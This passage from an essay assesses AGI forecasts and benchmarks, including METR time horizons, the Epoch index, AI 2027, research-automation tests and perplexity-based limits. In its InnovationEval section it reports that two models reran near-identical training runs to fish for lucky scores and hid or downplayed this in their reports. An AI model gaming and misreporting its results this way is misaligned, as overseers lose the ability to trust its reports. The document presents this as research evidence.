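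| 40 hours | Work year | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. The January set already had this weakness, since METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

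The doubling time also depends on which tasks and years the forecaster includes. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Seven doublings would take 38 months at the old rate and 30 at the new one. Measuring the trend from 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time to 89 days, or 20 months for seven doublings.

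Anyone who needs reliable work has to wait longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that models will need two more doublings, or 14 months on the older trend, to reach 80% success on tasks they now complete half the time. The gap was a little wider for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), about two and a half doublings below its 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

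### How much an error in the horizon matters

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have reduced that to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the difference just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though those results would have made it a better model. A few failures on easy tasks force the logistic curve to slope gently, so it stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve can fall steeply where the model starts to struggle. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The choice of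 tasks creates more uncertainty than the shape of the curve, and often means that the true horizon could be half or double the estimate.

Errors of this size have a modest effect on dates. If a horizon is twice as long as it should be, the forecast is off by one doubling, or four to seven months. If every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An untested bias could still make the doubling time wrong. If METR's stronger testers tended to do the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones.

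A more serious problem for forecasters is that each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

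The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. Some of the growth in that period may therefore have required little new ability. Horizons have continued to double quickly since then, so the easy stretch cannot explain the whole trend. But there could be another easy stretch, or a hard one, among tasks that take people months, and METR has no data on tasks that long.

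Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks this problem affects every measure of AI. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a scale that measures capability in equal units. Whether AI appears to be speeding up therefore depends partly on the scale used.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative is to combine many benchmarks without timing anybody. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method because most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. It starts from a table of which models got which scores on which benchmarks, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The basic formula is:

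expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(ability − difficulty)</sup>]

Here *s* is how sharply scores on a benchmark respond to ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose *s* is 1 and model A scores 50% on an old benchmark. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its ability is two units above A's. B scores 50% on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark is two units harder than the old one. If model C scores 88% on the new benchmark, its ability is two units above B's and four above A's, even though A and C have never taken the same test.

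The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 at the start of this period. Rising from there at 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 167 by November 2026, when Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. By this crude comparison, progress was about half a year ahead of the trend.

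Forecasters can use the index to compare models released years apart, but it does not define a score that counts as AGI. Adding harder benchmarks extends the scale, but if all of them leave out the same ability, the index will leave it out too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the index.

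### Benchmarks and gaps

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains one of the best-known attempts to derive a date from a benchmark. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters expect a superhuman coder to speed up AI research substantially, but it would not have to be an AGI under any of the usual definitions, so an AGI date requires another forecast.

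The simpler of the two methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extends the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The result depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. AI might shorten it by helping with research. One could also argue that later doublings should be easier, because a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from 16 hours to a work year then takes 21 months instead of 28, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon.

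In the other method, called "benchmarks and gaps", the forecasters first estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. Then they estimate how much longer it will take to close the gaps between an AI that saturates RE-Bench and one that can do the job. One gap is managing a large project, which requires deciding which approach to try first, dividing the work among a team of agents and fitting the results together.

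The consultancy FutureSearch used the same method but reached a later date. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* compares FutureSearch's forecast with those of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the original.

| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch, three forecasters | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |

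The medians are five years apart because the forecasters made different judgements, even though they all used the same two steps and could see the same benchmark results. They also adjusted their forecasts for things the method leaves out, which moved Lifland's median to 2030 and FutureSearch's to November 2033.

In a later update, the forecasters noticeably lengthened Lifland's timelines but still gave a substantial probability to a superhuman coder by 2027. After a critic pointed out that their RE-Bench forecast did not fit the trend in time horizons, they agreed that they should perhaps drop RE-Bench from the method. They still trusted time horizons, and according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project later called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

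*Comments on AI 2027* raises a more basic objection to the method, that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps turn up once AI has closed the old ones. This happened with chess. A reply in the same discussion says it was generally clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near AGI, but accepts that chess is a warning. RE-Bench is certainly closer to an AI researcher's job than chess is, which shortens the list of gaps but doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

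In its November update, METR looked for one such gap by adding tasks that require judgement, in which models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there were few such tasks, and METR found it hard to predict how quickly models would get better at them, which a forecaster has to do to put a date on AGI.

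As with the two research problems in the earlier example, the date also depends on whether people can close the gaps at the same time or only one after another, and a benchmark trend does not show which.

### Questions that resolve on test results

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, whoever writes a question decides in advance what will count as AGI. One long-running question asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do all of the following:

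- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from pictures of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

A stricter question about general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try.

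Criteria like these settle arguments about whether a forecast came true, but they also change what is being forecast. Two of the four conditions for weakly general AI are versions of tests whose history gives reason not to treat success as a sign of general intelligence. Requiring one system to meet all four makes the standard stricter, but meeting it would not show that the system could learn a new job.

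The date depends on whichever condition is met last, and that condition might be unimportant. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a language model explore an old Atari game or a robot assemble a toy car. Such a question could stay open after a system had met OpenAI's definition of AGI, only because nobody had run the test. A Metaculus date and AI 2027's date for a superhuman coder are therefore forecasts of different events, and they could be several years apart even if the forecasters agreed about how fast AI is improving.

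### How earlier forecasts turned out

The more aggressive forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on tdo's post that AI 2027 implied a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and about 75% that August, so models had made roughly half of the expected gain. Another commenter noted that AI 2027's accelerating curve implied an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was not much more than one hour.

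Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after his post, so a forecast of eight hours for August would have been too early by about that much.

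Forecasts of slower growth have not done better so far. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, but the prediction has another year to come true.

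METR's own forecast from March 2025 may also prove too slow. It gave an 80% chance that AI would first complete month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and the latest doubling time holds, the date would be around April 2027, close to the faster forecast and more than a year before the main range begins.

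Most of these errors amount to months, far less than anyone could have achieved using ARC-AGI-3's launch scores. Extending a trend on a scale with no upper limit seems a reasonable way to forecast that trend a year or two ahead. None of these results tests the other step, which is inferring performance in a real job from the benchmark. The early evidence on that step is less encouraging. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI 2027's original scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks, and found that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long at an 80% success rate.

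### Whether benchmarks caused the faster growth

Scores began to rise faster while benchmarks were becoming more prominent, but METR's time-horizon chart cannot have started the acceleration. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, and growth had already sped up in 2024, according to its figures. Other benchmarks might have contributed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures, including the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models. Benchmarks may have helped labs develop those models, but developing them also required much more computing power and an effective training method. Rising scores do not show how much each factor contributed.

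Computing power has grown fast enough to account for a lot of progress on its own. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better algorithms add to this by getting the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated their contribution at about sixfold a year. If a lab's computing power and algorithms both improved at these rates, it would have the equivalent of 15 times as much computing power each year. Its benchmark scores would rise even if it ran the benchmarks only on finished models.

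Some of the better algorithms may exist because researchers used benchmarks to decide which ideas to keep. If so, the figure for algorithms includes the benchmarks' contribution without showing it separately. AI-assisted research complicates the figure further, because it can shorten the doubling time even if nobody publishes a new benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

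Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Benchmarks could produce that gap by steering research toward the abilities they measure, but it could also arise without their influence, because reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks. A better comparison would use skills that a program can check but that no popular benchmark covers. If models had improved as much at those skills, benchmarks would deserve little of the credit. If they had improved much less, benchmarks probably influenced what the labs worked on, though the labs might have made as much progress overall without them.

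## Whether scores predict ability outside the test

Any claim about the distance to AGI assumes that a model with a high score can also do things not on the test. Psychologists have long worried about the same assumption in intelligence tests, which are useful only if they predict something besides performance on other intelligence tests.

### Construct validity

Constructs are things that researchers cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning skill. If a benchmark for intelligence has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, as Bean and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters*. If its validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

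A model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is the share of bugs for which its fix passes a set of automatic tests. Inferring from this score that the model can fix bugs assumes that the tests catch bad fixes. Inferring that it could work as a programmer also assumes that a model that fixes bugs well can design software and work out what users want. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence, and the conclusion that the model is close to AGI needs far more.

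Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. A benchmark consists of particular data and a scoring rule that somebody chose in a particular context, so it cannot represent an ability that is supposed to have no such limits. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, which no finite museum could do. Raji and colleagues see the same flaw in ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, when researchers treat them as measures of general visual or language understanding.

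This is a good reason not to call a benchmark general just because its tasks are varied. But a limited test can still predict performance well beyond the tasks it includes. A driving test covers a few streets on one afternoon, and a licensing agency can check whether it predicts safe driving by comparing results with accident records. Benchmark designers can similarly try to find out whether their scores predict performance on other tasks.

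Many benchmark creators do little to show that scores predict ability outside the test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. About 27% relied on convenient data, such as questions from existing exams. One example in the review is AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not show how it would handle the same problems with awkward numbers.

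A poorly justified benchmark may still predict ability outside the test well. The review is therefore better evidence that designers have not supported their claims than that the claims are false.

### Whether one ability explains most scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as they should if benchmarks measure something general. In 2023, David Ilić applied factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to language models' results on two public leaderboards, one of which covered 1,232 models. He found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. In the same year, Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties, worked with other researchers to analyse 29 models' results on 27 tasks. They needed three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

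The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on a similar regularity, since it assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. Ho and colleagues call this assumption over-simplified, but it produced a plausible ranking of about 200 models from about 40 benchmarks. Someone who knows a model's results on ten benchmarks can therefore make a decent guess about its result on an eleventh.

This common factor has simpler explanations than general intelligence. If a researcher measures the height, vocabulary and running speed of children aged 4 to 14, the three will be closely related, and one factor will explain most of the variation. That factor reflects age, since older children are taller, know more words and run faster, rather than an ability that all three depend on. Language models similarly differ enormously in size, training data and computing power, and a model with more of all three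 tends to be better at everything its developers train it to do. Developers who prepare a model carefully for one popular benchmark also tend to prepare it for the others.

Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

The factor is even less informative about abilities that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so a factor has nothing to explain. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. One factor could explain almost all the variation among models even if none of them could remember a conversation from the day before. Factor analysis can help predict which of two models will do better on a new test of a familiar kind, but it cannot show how far either is from human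 ability.

A stricter check would take models trained with the same amount of computing power and test them on skills their developers had not prepared them for. If one factor still explained most of the variation in their scores, training resources and benchmark preparation would be less likely explanations.

### Programmers and the code they accept

Studies of real work allow a more direct comparison. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

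Using AI did not save the programmers in the trial time, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. Those tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas the programmers had to satisfy their projects' standards for style, testing and documentation, many of them unwritten. The programmers also already knew the code well enough to work fast without help. Because the trial measured people using AI, its results depend on their habits as well as on the model, so it is weak evidence about what the model could have done alone.

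METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that the slowdown did not last. With newer tools, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out that AI had no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because as AI became more useful, more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

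METR has also compared automatic grading with the judgement of maintainers, the people responsible for a project. In a small 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. None of the code was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and inadequate tests.

A larger comparison in 2026 used SWE-bench Verified itself. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of its projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because they approved only 68% of the human-written fixes they were shown, all of which the projects had already accepted.

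If a model scores 80% on the benchmark and maintainers would accept half of its passing fixes, its usable success rate is 40%. Someone who reads 80% as the share of bugs the model can fix without supervision will therefore overestimate that share by a factor of two. The other fixes may still have value, since a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the code, and METR did not give the models this chance.

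Epoch AI's staff run a similar test on newer models, grading them on the organisation's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. An earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job had failed on every task. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a person to finish it, so the score does not measure the share of jobs that AI could take over.

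### Whether AI can do AI research

The gap matters most in AI research, because a model that could do this research by itself might speed up everything else. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) try to measure it with InnovationEval, a test in which a model must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

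Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Sol's method also seemed to copy older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing that helped.

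Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report didn't mention its own. People had to read the transcripts to find the problem. An automatic grader that looked only at the final scores could have recorded progress where there was none.

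Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles.

InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, SDPO, as its standard. SDPO's idea worked, which biases the comparison because human researchers also try many ideas that fail. Nobody knows how many human teams would have matched SDPO with the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a successful paper, but it does not show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

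*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), another benchmark from the same month, gives a much more favourable picture. It measures research taste by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given result. In each of its eight AI research tasks, the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that baseline with less than half the computing power, a 2.3-fold advantage, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

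The two results are compatible. TasteVal supplies the research problem and a reliable programmer, while InnovationEval requires the model to manage the whole project. A model could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still fail at the whole project because it cannot get a complicated method to work or admit that an idea has failed. The models also differ, since Opus 5.5 was not among those Owen and Bye describe.

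TasteVal also shows that forecasts can differ by years depending on which measure of progress the forecaster uses. Measured by the computing power they save, frontier models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by their final scores on the same tasks, they have doubled it every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

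### Reliability on easy questions

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, but a job usually requires it to succeed nearly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this difference on questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

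The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants, which might change the names or the layout but require the same skill. A model answers every question six times. Its consistency on one question is the probability that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct:

consistency = C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here *c* is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. The family's score is the product of the figures for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the family's score is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

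The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the family measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

This drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models are therefore dependable on most families and repeatedly fail on a few. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text. This fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that poor vision explains many of the failures on pattern tests.

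The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people tried each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers to the questions kept for the exam were right. The best models do better than that on a single try. A fair comparison would also have people answer all four variants several times.

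Small error rates add up in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 54% of the time. It can do better if it notices and corrects its errors, which is one reason a test of single answers doesn't show how well a model would do a whole job.

### Proofs that went beyond the scores

Benchmarks can also make AI look weaker than it is. In August 2026, the leading model on Humanity's Last Exam got more than four in ten questions wrong. By the end of November, Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture although its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was only 7.8%.

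Part of the explanation is that a model needs to find a proof only once. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt would probably fail on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one proof in 500 independent attempts. This is useful only if somebody can pick out the correct attempt, and in mathematics a computer often can. Kelly and colleagues mention Alpöge's version of a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

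Machine learning research has no such check. Its experiments are noisy, so a lucky result can look like a discovery, as happened with the repeated runs in InnovationEval. Sol could therefore settle a famous conjecture and still fall well short of the work in one machine learning paper.

The exam and the proofs also require different abilities. Humanity's Last Exam covers obscure facts from dozens of subjects, and a mathematician doesn't need to know about hummingbird tendons to prove theorems. An average across subjects can hide an exceptional ability in one of them. But even a test limited to mathematics would have missed these results if its hardest problems were ones that somebody had already solved.

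This means one score can mislead in both directions about the distance left to AGI. It can understate what AI will achieve on tasks where failed attempts do little harm and a program can recognise success, and overstate what it will achieve on tasks where every mistake matters and people have to find the mistakes themselves.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that developers compare how well their models predict a very large collection of data, which would not require anyone to choose tasks. He argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training models to make these predictions.

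A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

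Pachocki wants labs to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He suggests that perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

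OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar figures although they came almost three years apart. By this measure, OpenAI made hardly any progress in the period when its models learned to reason.

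Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

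| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

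His argument assumes that the capability index is accurate. The index averages benchmark scores, and some of its rise from GPT-4o to o3 could come from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. But this probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because training on verifiable tasks has also improved models at some kinds of work they weren't trained on. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an idea of how much perplexity misses. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose about half as fast as the record score for all open reasoning models. The same may not be true of the leading commercial models.

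Kaplan also objects that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, yet could be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch obvious tricks, but that subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. On balance, they support the proposal.

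Comparing labs is difficult even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The last piece of a word is often easy to guess from the first, so Anthropic's average prediction score per token looks better even if its models are no better at predicting the whole text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

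Even with these repairs, perplexity would not measure the distance to AGI. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go, which Pachocki lists among the problems with his proposal. Nobody knows which abilities appear at which level of perplexity either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted where on the graph each ability would appear.

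OpenAI's perplexity figures also show a sharp acceleration in 2026 that Epoch's benchmark index does not. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Faisal reports that Kaplan wants to combine a capability score for finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the labs to check the figures. The measure of research speed would come closest to recording what AI does outside a test, but researchers would still have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. METR's trials with programmers show how hard that becomes once people no longer want to work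 without it.

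## What benchmark designers gain from linking their tests to AGI

Few benchmark designers show that their scores predict ability outside the test, yet many present those scores as signs of progress toward AGI. Linking a benchmark to AGI can bring its designers money and publicity. Public records document many of these benefits but rarely show why a designer made a particular claim. A designer who profits from saying that AGI is far away may sincerely believe it, and may be right.

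### ARC Prize's donors and partners

ARC Prize describes itself as "dedicated to accelerating the development" of AGI, so it would struggle to deny that its tests relate to AGI. Chollet and his co-founder, Mike Knoop, paid for the first contest themselves. In January 2025, a few weeks after Kamradt joined OpenAI's livestream announcing o3, they turned the project into a foundation. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that the original benchmark had been relatively obscure, but that since the o3 test "nearly everyone in tech has heard of it".

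The foundation began accepting public donations that February. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists donations of $100,000 from Google, an undisclosed sum from the investment firm a16z, and $10,000 from Prime Intellect, the company that wants training environments based on prominent benchmarks. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3, so it takes money from companies whose models it tests.

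ARC Prize promises that donations do not affect its testing or scores, and says all the lab donors have accepted its standard testing policy. The promise does not cover which abilities ARC Prize tests next. Its donor page offers contributors the chance to "directly influence the direction of frontier AI research", and says that select donors may join advisory groups on the criteria for future benchmarks. This could let donors favour tests that suit them, but it isn't evidence that any have done so.

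Chollet and Knoop also have a business interest. They founded Ndea, a company looking for a route to AGI other than making today's models bigger, and ARC Prize says AGI will take "more than just scaling up existing AI models". Large models' low scores on ARC-AGI support the case for a company like Ndea. But Chollet argued in 2019, before Ndea existed, that skill gained from more training data is not intelligence, so the company cannot be the origin of his view.

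ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 at the headquarters of Y Combinator, a startup investor, where Chollet and OpenAI's Sam Altman held a public conversation about measuring intelligence on the path to AGI. Altman's presence gave the benchmark publicity. OpenAI probably risked little by taking part, because its competitors' models had also scored below 1% and any later improvement would look impressive.

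ARC Prize acknowledged in its November 2025 announcement that organisations were eager to publicise their scores on its benchmark, partly to promote models at product launches and to help young startups raise money. It was pleased that people found the benchmark so valuable, but complained that self-reported scores were often not comparable.

ARC Prize has also sought influence in government, advising the White House to support a variety of independent evaluation organisations and set up a federal hub for benchmarking. ARC Prize (2025) says that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 included these recommendations. ARC Prize would be an obvious candidate for such support, although others may have recommended the same policies, and independent testing could be a good idea whoever benefits.

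### Publicity from low scores and high ones

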